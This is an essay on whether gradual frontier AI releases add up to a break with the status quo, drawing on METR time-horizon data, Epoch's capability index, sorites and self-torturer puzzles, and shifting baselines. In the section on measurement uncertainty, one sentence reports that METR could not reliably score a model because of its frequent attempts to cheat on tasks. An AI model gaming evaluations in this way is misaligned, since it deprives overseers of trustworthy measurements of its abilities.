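# Small steps in AI capability and the question of when AI development departs from the status quo

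## Why no single AI release looks like a break with the past

Companies that develop general-purpose AI release new models every few months, and each is usually a little more capable than the last. Few of these releases have looked like a break with the past, but models a few years apart differ greatly. In 2023 the best models could do programming jobs that take a skilled person a few minutes; by the spring of 2026 the best could do jobs that take two working days. AI development may have stopped being a continuation of what people were used to, perhaps without any single turning point. Whether it has, and whether anyone can say when, affects who must justify what when a company wants to release its next model.

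### What comes out, and how often

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at its time. The term describes a model's rank, not a fixed level of ability, so a model stops being a frontier model as better ones are released. GPT-4 was a frontier model when the American company OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it no longer is.

METR, a research group in Berkeley, tests how well AI models carry out long tasks. Its public log of the models it has measured, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives a fair idea of how often new models are released. Between August 2025 and April 2026, METR added OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, roughly one every two months. Over the same period, it added Anthropic's Claude models Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR skips some releases, so the actual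 pace was, if anything, faster.

Developers use version numbers that present each model as an upgrade, so a customer who sees 5.3 after 5.2 expects the same product, somewhat improved. By late 2026, even a new flagship could draw almost no comment. In *AI #196*, an issue of his very detailed weekly newsletter on the field, Zvi Mowshowitz got to OpenAI's new Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 only after the stock market and a series of mathematical proofs, and introduced them with the words "lost in all this".

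People who track AI progress professionally have had a similar impression. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. By August he judged that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without "any very large jumps", even though developers had completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

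### Comparing models that are years apart

Researchers usually compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks work well for models of similar strength but badly over long periods, because models come to solve nearly all the tasks. This usually happens within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. GPT-4 would have scored near zero on a test hard enough to separate the models of 2026, and the tests that suited GPT-4 are now too easy to be useful. Researchers therefore use scales that can last longer than any one test, and two of them recur throughout the debate.

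One is the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed to rate a model by the length of the jobs it can do, where length means the time a skilled human needs. METR pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt its tasks, and for each task takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then sets an AI model to work on the same tasks, six times each, and records how often the model succeeds. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline. The curve has the form

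P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the human time for a task, P(t) the model's chance of completing it, and s a number for how steeply the chance falls off. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. That value h is the 50% time horizon.

A model's chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no cutoff at h or any other length. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first figures for that model: 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Putting these two values into the formula gives an s of about 0.6, and the resulting curve gives the model roughly one chance in three of completing a sixteen-hour task. The choice of 50% is a convention, and a stricter threshold makes every model look far weaker.

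METR spends much of its page correcting misreadings of the term "time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes several times faster than a human would, so the term does not mean that the model works for two hours. Nor does it mean that the model can do half of everything people do in two hours. Most jobs are messier than the test tasks, which are self-contained pieces of software work with answers that a program can check. The humans also start these tasks with as little context as a new hire has on the first day.

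The other scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, a single score per model that Epoch AI combines from 41 benchmarks. The trick is to estimate two things together: how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is. Where several models have taken several of the same tests, the overlaps tie the tests to one another, and a good result on a hard test then raises a model's score more than a good result on an easy one. In the simplest notation, a model of capability C should score

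1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a says how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half the marks.

The resulting number means little by itself, so Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert it into expected test results. For example, GPT-5 mini, at a medium setting, has an ECI of about 142. It scored 78% on a set of mock competition math problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. GPT-5 nano, whose ECI is three points lower, scored 8% on FrontierMath. Differences in ECI can be compared meaningfully, but a model at 150 is not a fifth more capable than one at 125, because Epoch chose both the zero and the size of the unit.

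### From three and a half minutes to sixteen hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% time horizon of the original GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it had evaluated in March, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives the figure as roughly 16 hours and repeats METR's caution that it is noisy. The horizon grew about 270-fold in three years.

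METR changed its method during this period, but the new task suite does not explain the rise from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours, because both figures come from that suite. METR had run GPT-4 on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew the model. The January revision enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a human eight hours or longer. Estimates fell for old models and rose for some recent ones: GPT-4 went from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214. In March METR also corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting.

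The estimates are weaker at the upper end. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the new suite and relied on estimates for the rest. In a March note on its assumptions, METR (2026) guessed that errors in the task lengths might inflate the best models' horizons enough to warrant a cut of around 30%, and could not exclude a cut of 60%. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which held the record that February, ran from 5 to 66 hours. When Mythos Preview followed, METR added a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June it could not get a dependable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended on how the model's frequent attempts to cheat were scored (METR, 2026).

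These uncertainties affect estimates of how much AI capability has changed, but even the lowest estimate is large. Applying the largest downward correction METR could not exclude to Mythos Preview would cut its time horizon from 16 hours to about six and a half, which is still more than a hundred times GPT-4's.

A factor of 270 is just over eight doublings, or one every four and a half months. If a developer had released a model every two months over those three years, each of the eighteen releases would have needed to lengthen the horizon by only 37%. The real steps were less even, but the calculation shows how the two impressions are compatible, since a 37% improvement is well within METR's margin of error for a single recent model.

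Exponential growth also has no point that stands out from the rest. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, it grows by the same factor over any two years, and the curve has the same shape from every point on it. Lee notes that METR's well-known chart has a logarithmic axis, on which steady doubling appears as a straight line. On an ordinary axis, the latest few models rise steeply and everything earlier lies flat along the bottom. A chart from December 2024 would have shown the same pattern, with OpenAI's o1 at 40 minutes far above GPT-4 at 4 minutes, so the steep rise doesn't show that the latest models are unusual. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, says in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that from anywhere on an exponential curve, things look "impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you". He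 concludes that the feeling of having arrived at a critical moment is very bad evidence that one has.

### Who has to give reasons

Where AI development breaks with the past is more than a question of measurement, because the burden of proof depends on it.

The status quo is the state of affairs that people treat as normal, and they expect anyone who wants to leave it to give reasons. The point of departure is the model, date or capability level at which AI development no longer counts as a continuation of the status quo. Suppose a company is about to release a model and a government adviser wants to stop the release. The adviser must justify stopping it if the model continues the status quo, but the company must justify going ahead if the model departs from it.

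The burden of proof matters mainly when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose tests leave open whether a model would help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. On the same evidence, the release goes ahead if it counts as a continuation of the status quo, because objectors must then prove it is dangerous, but not if it counts as a departure, because the developer must then prove it is safe. Arguments over whether something is new are therefore often about which side loses if neither can prove its case. Other fields also place the burden on whoever wants to change the status quo. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, whereas an official who wants to ban a food that people have eaten for generations has to show that it does harm.

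The phrase "status quo" can refer to a level of capability or to a pace of improvement. A developer may correctly say that the industry normally releases a better model every couple of months, while a critic may also be right that a model able to do two days of skilled work is nothing like what people had in mind when they came to accept that practice. If steady improvement counts as the status quo, no model that arrives on schedule can depart from it, however capable. Anyone who appeals to the status quo should therefore say which meaning they intend, and as of what date.

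### Three questions that people run together

Disputes about when AI development departs from the status quo tend to mix up three questions: whether a large change has happened, whether it happened at a single point, and whether a rule needs such a point. These questions can have different answers.

The comparison of GPT-4 with Mythos Preview shows a large change on well-specified software tasks, but how far that change extends is an open question. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show models handling far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark horizons imply, and that the gap is growing. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks, and the results were uneven. According to Newsroom America's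 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. This evidence gives good reason to doubt that a 270-fold longer horizon means anything like 270 times as much useful work, but not to think that the models of 2026 are much the same as those of 2023. Naam himself calls what today's models do in practice impressive.

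It is harder to tell whether the change happened at a single point, partly because outsiders see only some of the models. In a November 2026 report, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, though Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a sudden step at Mythos and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. When he includes the models Anthropic has used internally, he sees a steady acceleration instead. The apparent step may have come from Anthropic's choice of which models to release.

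Whether a rule needs a cutoff does not depend on whether the data contain one. People become adults gradually, but the law still sets a voting age. Income has no natural dividing points either, but there the law can use a tax that rises by degrees instead of a single cutoff. So one can consistently hold that AI has changed greatly, that no single release changed it, and that a rule should still set a cutoff. People go wrong when they treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another, either concluding that little has changed because no release was a break, or assuming that one release must be responsible because much has changed.

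AI developers have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, chosen in advance, at which they must adopt stricter safeguards or make a decision. A developer's safety framework is its published policy linking these thresholds to safeguards, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Some thresholds cover what a model could help an attacker do, and one Anthropic threshold covers a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Measuring an ability is a separate job from deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, and different people may do each. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 that September, it asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and stated that it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in the company's policies.

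## Testing the argument that no single step matters

If applied at every release, the argument that no single step matters would mean that no AI model ever needs special treatment, however capable models become. Yet it sounds reasonable for any one release. Anyone who proposes to treat a new model differently from earlier ones will be told that it is only slightly more capable than the last, that nobody thought the last one needed special treatment, and that so small a difference can hardly matter.

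Philosophers have known this kind of argument, called a sorites after the Greek word for a heap, for more than two thousand years. It moves from a clear case to an absurd conclusion by many steps, each too small to matter. Most philosophers think it contains a mistake, but they disagree about what the mistake is, and their answers have different consequences for someone who has to write a rule.

### From heaps of wheat to AI models

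The original puzzle concerns grains of wheat, and its author was probably Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. In premises, much as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* gives them, it goes:

- One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
- If one grain does not make a heap, neither do two.
- If two grains do not make a heap, neither do three.
- And so on, up to a million grains.
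- So a million grains do not make a heap.

The argument uses only one rule of logic, that "P" and "if P then Q" together give Q. Every premise after the first is an instance of the tolerance premise, the general claim that a single small step never changes whether a description applies.

Let M1 be an early AI model that everyone agrees needs no special treatment beyond normal release practice. M2, M3 and so on are its successors, in order of increasing capability.

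1. M1 needs no special treatment.
2. If Mn needs none, neither does the slightly more capable Mn+1.
3. So no model in the series ever needs any.

Someone who believes that no possible model could need special treatment can accept this conclusion. The argument is a paradox only for people who think the conclusion is false of some model, such as a model M100 that could shut down a country's power grid unaided. Anyone who grants that M100 needs special treatment can run the argument backwards, starting from M100.

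1. M100 needs special treatment.
2. If Mn+1 needs it, so does the slightly less capable Mn.
3. So every model in the series needs it, including M1.

Ancient writers already knew that sorites arguments come in such pairs, one adding grains and one removing them, according to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997). The second premise is the same claim in both arguments. "If Mn needs no special treatment, neither does Mn+1" and "If Mn+1 needs it, so does Mn" both rule out only the situation in which Mn needs no special treatment and Mn+1 does. The tolerance premise therefore cannot support permission over restriction, since a developer who relies on it to defend a release has accepted the premise that a critic needs to restrict every model ever made.

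The permissive version still sounds more natural, probably because of the order in which models appear. At each release, the harmless predecessor is already on the market, while M100 is hypothetical. A regulator who began with a ban and relaxed it one model at a time, starting with the most capable, would find the restrictive version just as natural.

### Where the tolerance premise goes wrong

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, describes general principles like the tolerance premise as compelling but widely agreed to be false. Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, pointed out that giving up the premise does not by itself solve the paradox. If the premise is false, some step should violate it, but no step that anyone can name seems to.

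Epistemicists, of whom the British philosopher Timothy Williamson is the best known, think that one step does make the difference but that nobody can find out which. On their view, vague words have sharp boundaries, and vagueness is only our ignorance of where those boundaries lie. For example, some number of grains is too few to make a heap, but one more grain would be enough. They think people's use of a word fixes its boundary in a way too complicated for anyone to trace.

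Williamson explains this ignorance by a margin for error. If I cannot reliably tell two neighbouring cases apart, I can know that a description fits one only if it also fits the other, since otherwise I would be right by luck. Suppose the hidden boundary falls between M40 and M41, and nobody can reliably tell apart models within three places of each other. Then the last model anyone can know needs no special treatment is M37, and the first anyone can know needs it is M44. If the developer must know that a model needs no special treatment, restriction starts at M38. If objectors must instead know that a model needs it, restriction starts at M44. Whether the six models from M38 to M43 are restricted therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof, even though the boundary is the same in both cases.

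Many philosophers find the sharp boundary hard to believe. Dinis (2017), in *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox*, reports the complaint that nobody uses the word "heap" as if one grain could matter, so it is hard to see how usage could make one grain matter. The objection has less force for AI if "needs special treatment" means that an ordinary release would do more harm than good. The harm a release does doesn't depend on how people use words, so there may well be an undiscovered fact about where the boundary lies.

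Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine, hold that the meaning of a vague word leaves several ways of making it precise, with no hidden boundary to discover. A statement is true if it is true on all of these ways, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose the meaning of "needs special treatment" allows us to count M39, M40 or M41 as the last model that needs none. Whichever we choose, there is a last such model, so "Some model is the last that needs none" is true. But "M40 is the last that needs none" is true on only one of the three choices, so it is neither true nor false. The tolerance premise is therefore false, although it is not false of any particular step.

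Critics of supervaluationism dislike that it allows "some model is the last" to be true although it is not true of any particular model. Whatever its merits as logic, the theory describes a rule-maker's position rather well. A rule-maker who draws the line after M40 is making a decision, not reporting a finding, and could just as legitimately have drawn it after M39 or M41, though not after M2. The rule-maker must also treat related cases consistently, so that if M41 needs special treatment, M45 does too. Dinis notes that supervaluationists say little about what makes a way of drawing the line acceptable, and this is likely to be the main point of disagreement in AI policy.

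Diana Raffman's contextualist account draws on how people judge a row of colour patches that shades imperceptibly from blue into green. People always give two neighbouring patches the same name when they see them together. Someone who goes along the row one patch at a time will still switch from "blue" to "green" somewhere, but if she looked back at that moment, she would call the previous patch green too. She never gives two neighbours different names in the same context. According to Raffman, the tolerance premise is true of patches judged in pairs but false of patches judged singly, and the paradox comes from confusing the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that this explains how speakers behave but not what is true of the patches.

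Speakers' behaviour is what matters to someone who runs a review process. A reviewer who always compares the new model with its predecessor will probably keep giving the same verdict, whereas one who judges each model alone may at some point switch. If this second reviewer switches at M41, she should expect M40 to seem, in retrospect, to have needed special treatment too. On Raffman's account, she would have had that impression of the preceding model wherever she switched, so it is poor evidence that she switched too late.

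### How small losses of truth add up

Degree theorists think statements can be partly true. In their view, each step of the argument is very nearly true, but the conclusions become a little less true with each step.

Write v(n) for the degree to which "Mn needs no special treatment" is true, from 1 for wholly true to 0 for wholly false. Suppose v stays at 1 up to M10, then falls by 0.1 with each model until it reaches 0 at M20. The usual rule for conditionals, from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, is that if P is true to degree p and Q to degree q, "if P then Q" is true to degree

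min(1, 1 − p + q)

For the step from M15 to M16, where v falls from 0.5 to 0.4, this gives 1 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The instances of the tolerance premise for all ten steps between M10 and M20 have this value, and the other instances are wholly true. Every instance is therefore at least 0.9 true, which would explain why people accept the premise.

The guarantee weakens as we chain the steps together. If P is true to degree p and "if P then Q" is true to degree c, we can be sure only that Q is true to at least degree p + c − 1. Starting from M10, one step guarantees 1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.9 for M11. The second step guarantees 0.8 for M12, the fifth 0.5 for M15, and the tenth nothing for M20. In general, N steps that each fall short of full truth by d guarantee no more than 1 − Nd.

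The formula implies that smaller, more frequent releases make the argument more persuasive without making its conclusion any truer. If a developer divides the same progress into a hundred small releases instead of ten larger ones, each conditional rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and becomes even harder to dispute. But there are ten times as many conditionals, so the total loss is still 1.

Degree theories also have odd results. A contributor to AskPhilosophers objects that they make some plainly false statements half true. In "M16 needs no special treatment, but the weaker M15 does", for example, the first half is true to degree 0.4 and the second to degree 0.5. If "and" takes the lower of two values, as in one common version, the whole statement is 0.4 true. *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making* (Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov, 2015) gives a stricter rule, max(0, p + q −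 1) for values p and q, which makes the statement wholly false, as it should be. But under that rule, joining a half-true sentence to itself with "and" also produces a wholly false statement.

Halpern (2004), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, asks the more practical question of where the numbers are supposed to come from. "M16 needs no special treatment to degree 0.4" is precise, but nobody knows how to check it. Using three values, "yes", "no" and "borderline", avoids false precision but replaces one sharp boundary with two. A policy that adds a grey zone between permitted and restricted models has the same problem, since someone must still decide where the zone begins and ends. Degrees are still attractive to a rule-maker because they suggest safeguards that rise gradually with capability, and those need no exact truth values.

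An adviser cannot learn from any of the four accounts which model to treat differently. A distinction in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) helps to explain why. Under normative uncertainty, a standard exists but the facts are unknown, while under normative indeterminacy, people have not yet agreed on a standard. More testing helps with the first. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz argue that mathematics alone cannot settle what counts as a safe AI system and that the people affected have to deliberate about it. They write mainly about systems used in welfare, policing and transport, but the same problem applies to thresholds for frontier models. Better tests can place a model more exactly on a scale without settling how much ability is too much.

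### When every step seems worth taking

A person can reject the tolerance premise and still find a good reason to take each next step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* covers such cases, where each choice in a series seems to serve a person's concerns but the series as a whole does not. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn.

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, controlled by a dial with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting, for which he receives $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each week he has a clear reason to take the money. By setting 1,000 he is in agony and would gladly give back all $10 million to return to 0. His preferences run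 in a circle, since he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, yet prefers 0 to 1,000. None of these preferences looks strange by itself. Quinn wrote that "Most of us are like him in one way or another" (quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, 2013), referring to people who eat one more bite or smoke one more cigarette.

*Harrassment, Racism, & "Harmless Torturers"* (Sanchez 2014) quotes a companion case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, in which many people act and others suffer. At first, each of a thousand torturers inflicted severe pain on one victim. Now each presses a button that turns up the current very slightly on all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse, so each can claim to have done no harm. Kagan (2011) describes the general structure of such cases, in which the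 result is bad if enough people do something, yet it seems to make no difference whether any one of them does it.

A developer's position can resemble either case. Each release brings in revenue and adds a risk that may be too small for anyone to detect, and the developer or the industry may end up in a situation it would have paid to avoid.

### Is any single step a bad bargain?

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argued that Quinn's reasoning is mistaken and applied their answer to group cases like Parfit's. *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, by Tenenbaum and Raffman, describes their argument. The self-torturer gets a trial period in which he tries the settings in many different orders and describes each with a phrase such as "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". He is then shown the statistics. At one setting he may have said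 "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time, and at the next 96% and 4%. He felt no difference, but the record is evidence that there is one, so he should expect slightly more pain at the higher setting. The extra pain must stop being worth $10,000 somewhere on the dial.

Arithmetic supports them. Suppose that at setting 1,000 the man would pay $15 million to be free of the pain. If the harms of the steps add up to that total, the average step costs him $15,000 and pays him $10,000, so at least one step costs him more than it pays, whatever he feels at the time. By the same reasoning, none of the torturers in Parfit's case is harmless. Each adds a thousandth of an agony to each of a thousand victims, which adds up to one agony, as much as he caused in the old days.

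Tenenbaum and Raffman have two objections. The first is that the man may care only about how he feels now, which the statistics do not change. I find this weak if he will wear the device for life, because he has every reason to care how he will feel on all the other days. The second objection is better. Suppose that smoking causes cancer by chance, and each cigarette has the same tiny probability of causing the fatal mutation. Each cigarette then brings the same pleasure and the same risk, so if one is worth smoking, so is the next, and there is no tipping point to find in the statistics. A smoker may still think that a lifetime of smoking is not worth the near-certainty of cancer.

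The same could be true of AI releases. If each carried an independent 1% chance of disaster, eighteen releases would carry a chance of about 16.5%, or one in six. No release would be riskier than the one before, yet someone who accepted 1% each time could still think one in six far too high. A review of each release on its own would miss the problem, which is the practice of repeatedly releasing models at that level of risk. In reality, the risk probably changes as models improve, so there could still be a tipping point.

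Tenenbaum and Raffman base their own solution on vague projects, their term for aims, such as writing a book or living free of pain, that no single moment completes or ruins. A person with such a project must do enough to carry it out, and may act for its sake at a particular moment even when something else would be better for that moment alone. The self-torturer may therefore refuse $10,000 at setting 10, even though the next turn would have been worth it by itself. Tenenbaum called this non-segmentation in a talk reported in The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do* (2009). It means that stopping can be right when a choice is one of a series, even if going on would be right when the same choice comes only once.

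Elson thinks no new theory of rationality is necessary, because the self-torturer's problem is an ordinary sorites. He begins with a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path, before nightfall in ten hours. Suppose a cairn takes exactly 15 stones, each stone takes half an hour, and an unfinished pile is worthless. The shepherd should relax for two and a half hours and then start. But "cairn" is vague, and if one stone never matters, he can always wait a little longer, so he ends the day with no cairn. The mistake is again the tolerance premise, in the form "one more delay cannot make the difference".

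Elson then gives the self-torturer exact preferences. Each setting adds money worth five units, and the total pain at a setting is roughly 1.333 raised to the power of that setting. The best place to stop is setting 10, because the tenth turn adds about 4.4 units of pain for 5 units of money, while the eleventh adds about 5.9. By setting 16 he is worse off than if he had never begun. Real preferences are less exact, so nobody can say whether the best place to stop is 9, 10 or 12. On Elson's view, "one more turn is always worth it" is still false, just as "one more grain never makes a heap" is.

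Elson also notices that the shepherd and the self-torturer should act differently once they have gone too far. When it is too late to finish the cairn, the shepherd may as well enjoy the rest of the day. A self-torturer at setting 30 has passed the best place to stop, but he should still stop because 31 is worse. Risk from AI is mostly like the self-torturer's pain in this respect. Having passed a sensible stopping point is a poor argument for developers to go on, unless everything that stopping there was meant to prevent has already happened.

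### Fixing an arbitrary stopping point in advance

Elson's disagreement with Tenenbaum and Raffman matters more for the theory of rational choice than for what the man with the device should do. Both sides think he may stop at a low setting, and neither can tell him exactly which one. Quinn advised comparing only settings far enough apart to feel different, choosing a good one as the stopping point at the outset, and refusing any offers to go past it.

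This plan faces a challenge when the man reaches his chosen stopping point, say setting 10. Turning to 11 will cause no extra pain that he can feel and will pay him $10,000, just as the turn to 10 did. It is unclear why he should stop at 10 when he could equally well have planned to stop at 11. White (2017) considers the plan-based solution incomplete.

Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, gives part of an answer by separating preferring one option to another from appraising an option by itself, for instance as terrible. The man prefers setting 11 to setting 10, but he can appraise both as acceptable, and he appraises 1,000 as terrible. That gives him a reason to stop somewhere in the acceptable range even though he will always like the next setting better. Andreou therefore rejects Duncan MacIntosh's conclusion that a man with these preferences should go all the way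 to 1,000 because no single move leaves him worse off than before. She also finds it misleading to say, as people usually do, that the man's choices lead him to a setting that serves his preferences worse than the one he started from, because preferences that run in a circle don't rank the settings from best to worst. Whatever setting he stops at, there is another that he likes better.

It does not give him a reason to stop at 10 in particular, and Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov argue that he needs none. They imagine three people who must agree where numbers between 0 and 1 start to count as "close to 1". The three may settle on 3/4 and be unable to say why they did not choose 3001/4000. People then feel that no boundary is possible. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov consider this a fallacy, in which the lack of a justification for any particular boundary is "mistaken for the impossibility" of drawing one.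 When a rule must be exact and nothing singles out one value, an arbitrary choice is unavoidable and rational.

The best reply to someone who asks "why 10 and not 11?" is that there is no reason to prefer 10, but the same question would arise at any other setting, so it cannot be a reason to move. If it were, the man would have a reason to go all the way to 1,000. Some settings are still better than others. At 0 he gives up money he could have had for almost no pain, and at 900 he is in agony.

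One advantage of fixing the stopping point in advance is that the man can compare whole outcomes, such as $100,000 with no noticeable pain against $10 million with agony. Once he has started, he only compares each step with the next, and the next step comes with a payment. A developer that sets its stopping rule before training a model can also compare whole outcomes, whereas after training it has a finished product and customers waiting. The exact stopping point can be arbitrary, as long as it lies within a range that the rule-maker can defend.

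### Sorites arguments and slippery slopes

A sorites argument differs from a slippery slope argument, though people often call any worry about small steps a slippery slope. A sorites argument is about what is true of each case, for example that if M40 needs no special treatment, neither does M41. A slippery slope argument is a prediction that taking one step will cause people to take others. Someone might argue that releasing M40 will make the release of M60 more likely, even if M40 itself is harmless.

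The argument is a prediction, so evidence can support or undermine it. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American legal scholar Eugene Volokh treats a slippery slope as any situation in which a first decision, which you might like, makes others more likely to later make a second decision that you oppose. One mechanism he describes is small-change tolerance. People have limited time and attention and seldom fight changes that look minor, so a group can sometimes get through ten small changes what it could never have got all at once.

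Both kinds of argument involve the idea that a small step never matters. The idea is false as a principle of logic, but the habit of believing it can make a slope slippery, because people who reason this way at each step will take every step. A critic can therefore reject the permissive sorites and still warn that decision-makers are likely to fall for it.

A slippery slope warning needs its own evidence. Someone who opposes the release of M40 because of what it will lead to should be able to say who will be more likely to approve M60, and why. Perhaps customers will have come to depend on the product, or reviewers will use M40 as the standard for the next review. The prediction is weak if a firm rule already stands between M40 and M60 and the people who enforce it have held to such rules before. People can also use slippery slope arguments against restrictions. Volokh's examples include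 the fear that registering guns will make it easier to confiscate them later, and a developer could similarly object that a mild reporting rule will make stricter rules easier to impose. Both sides can use the slippery slope, as they can the sorites, but with the slippery slope one side may have better evidence than the other.

### How well the argument fits AI

In these puzzles, one person makes a long series of choices, each a tiny step along a single scale, and harm builds up smoothly. AI development only partly shares each of these features.

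The steps between AI models are coarser than single grains added to a heap. Getting from a clear non-heap to a clear heap takes many thousands of grains. The growth in METR's time horizon from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview would take only eighteen steps of 37%, which leaves few places where a boundary could fall. Nobody would accept that making a heap 37% larger never matters. The capability scale is also less simple than a count of grains. One model can be better than another at finding security flaws but worse at biology, in which case "slightly more capable" has no clear meaning until someone specifies the task.

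Measuring the steps does not solve the sorites paradox, because someone can count grains exactly and still not know where heaps begin. Measurement is more useful against the self-torturer's reasoning, because a user may notice no difference between two releases whose success rates differ measurably. METR's success rates from repeated runs are the kind of record that Arntzenius and McCarthy wanted to give the self-torturer.

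Much then depends on how evaluators treat small differences. Halpern imagines a robot that tastes coffee with a slightly unreliable sensor, which measures sugar in units of ten grains. To allow for errors, the robot reports two cups as equally sweet whenever their readings are no more than one unit apart. It always reports cups one grain apart as the same, but never cups thirty grains apart. The sensor readings have a consistent order, so the mistake would be to infer from a series of "same" reports that the first and last cups are equally sweet. Likewise, an evaluator could be right eighteen times in a row that a new model is "not clearly different" from the previous one, and the last model could still be clearly different from the first. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by keeping their estimates as well as their verdicts.

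AI development combines Quinn's case and Parfit's because several companies make the choices. It is as if several people could turn the same dial, with $10,000 going to whoever turns it and the current going to everyone. A company that fixes its own stopping point in advance has solved its part of the problem, but the others keep turning the dial. Dietz argues in *What We Together Ought to Do* that a group can itself have a reason to act, and that this may give each member a reason to do its part, but only when the others will do theirs. This fits a developer that says it would hold back if its competitors did. But if each release adds harm of its own, as Arntzenius and McCarthy's reasoning suggests, a company has a reason not to add that harm, whatever its competitors do.

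Unlike the self-torturer, who can never turn the dial back, AI developers can sometimes reverse a step. OpenAI has withdrawn the original GPT-4, and any company can do the same with a model that runs only on its own computers. But it can't recall a model whose files the public has already downloaded, or make competitors forget that something is possible. A company that can go back may learn by going slightly too far. Irreversible steps don't allow this, so they call for an earlier stopping point.

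Harm may also rise unevenly. A small gain in ability could supply the last missing part of a dangerous task and so cause a large jump in harm, just as the last digit of a combination opens a safe. Where that happens, the tolerance premise is not even plausible. Explaining why that step matters doesn't require a theory of vagueness, such as those epistemicists and supervaluationists use to argue about the last grain before a heap.

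## Keeping the reference point fixed when change is gradual

A reviewer who knows that small steps add up can still miss a large change, because she compares each new model with what she has come to regard as normal. If her idea of normal moves with the models, the difference she sees stays small however much they have changed overall. A reference point that moves this way is called a shifting baseline, a term from fisheries research.

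Suppose the temperature rises by r degrees a year, and people compare this year's weather with the weather of L years ago. They will find it rL degrees warmer than normal in the first decade of warming and still only rL degrees warmer in the tenth. Steady doubling works the same way, except that the constant is a ratio. If a quantity doubles every d months and people compare it with its value L months earlier, it always seems to have grown by a factor of

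2^(L/d)

METR's time horizons doubled about every four and a half months. At that rate, a model's time horizon is about 1.4 times that of a model two months older and about 40 times that of a model two years older. Both ratios would stay the same if the trend continued for another decade.

### Forgetting, replacement and tolerated exceptions

In his 2005 book *Collapse*, the American geographer Jared Diamond used the term "creeping normality" to describe how people accept a large change because it happens in small steps. He had wondered how the people of Easter Island could have cut down their last tree, and he suspected that the forest had disappeared too slowly for anyone to recognize a moment to object. Archaeologists have since disputed much of his account of the island. The term also describes only an outcome, which can result from at least three processes that need different remedies.

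The reference point can shift within a lifetime, when people who saw the earlier state forget it, or remember it but stop using it as their standard.

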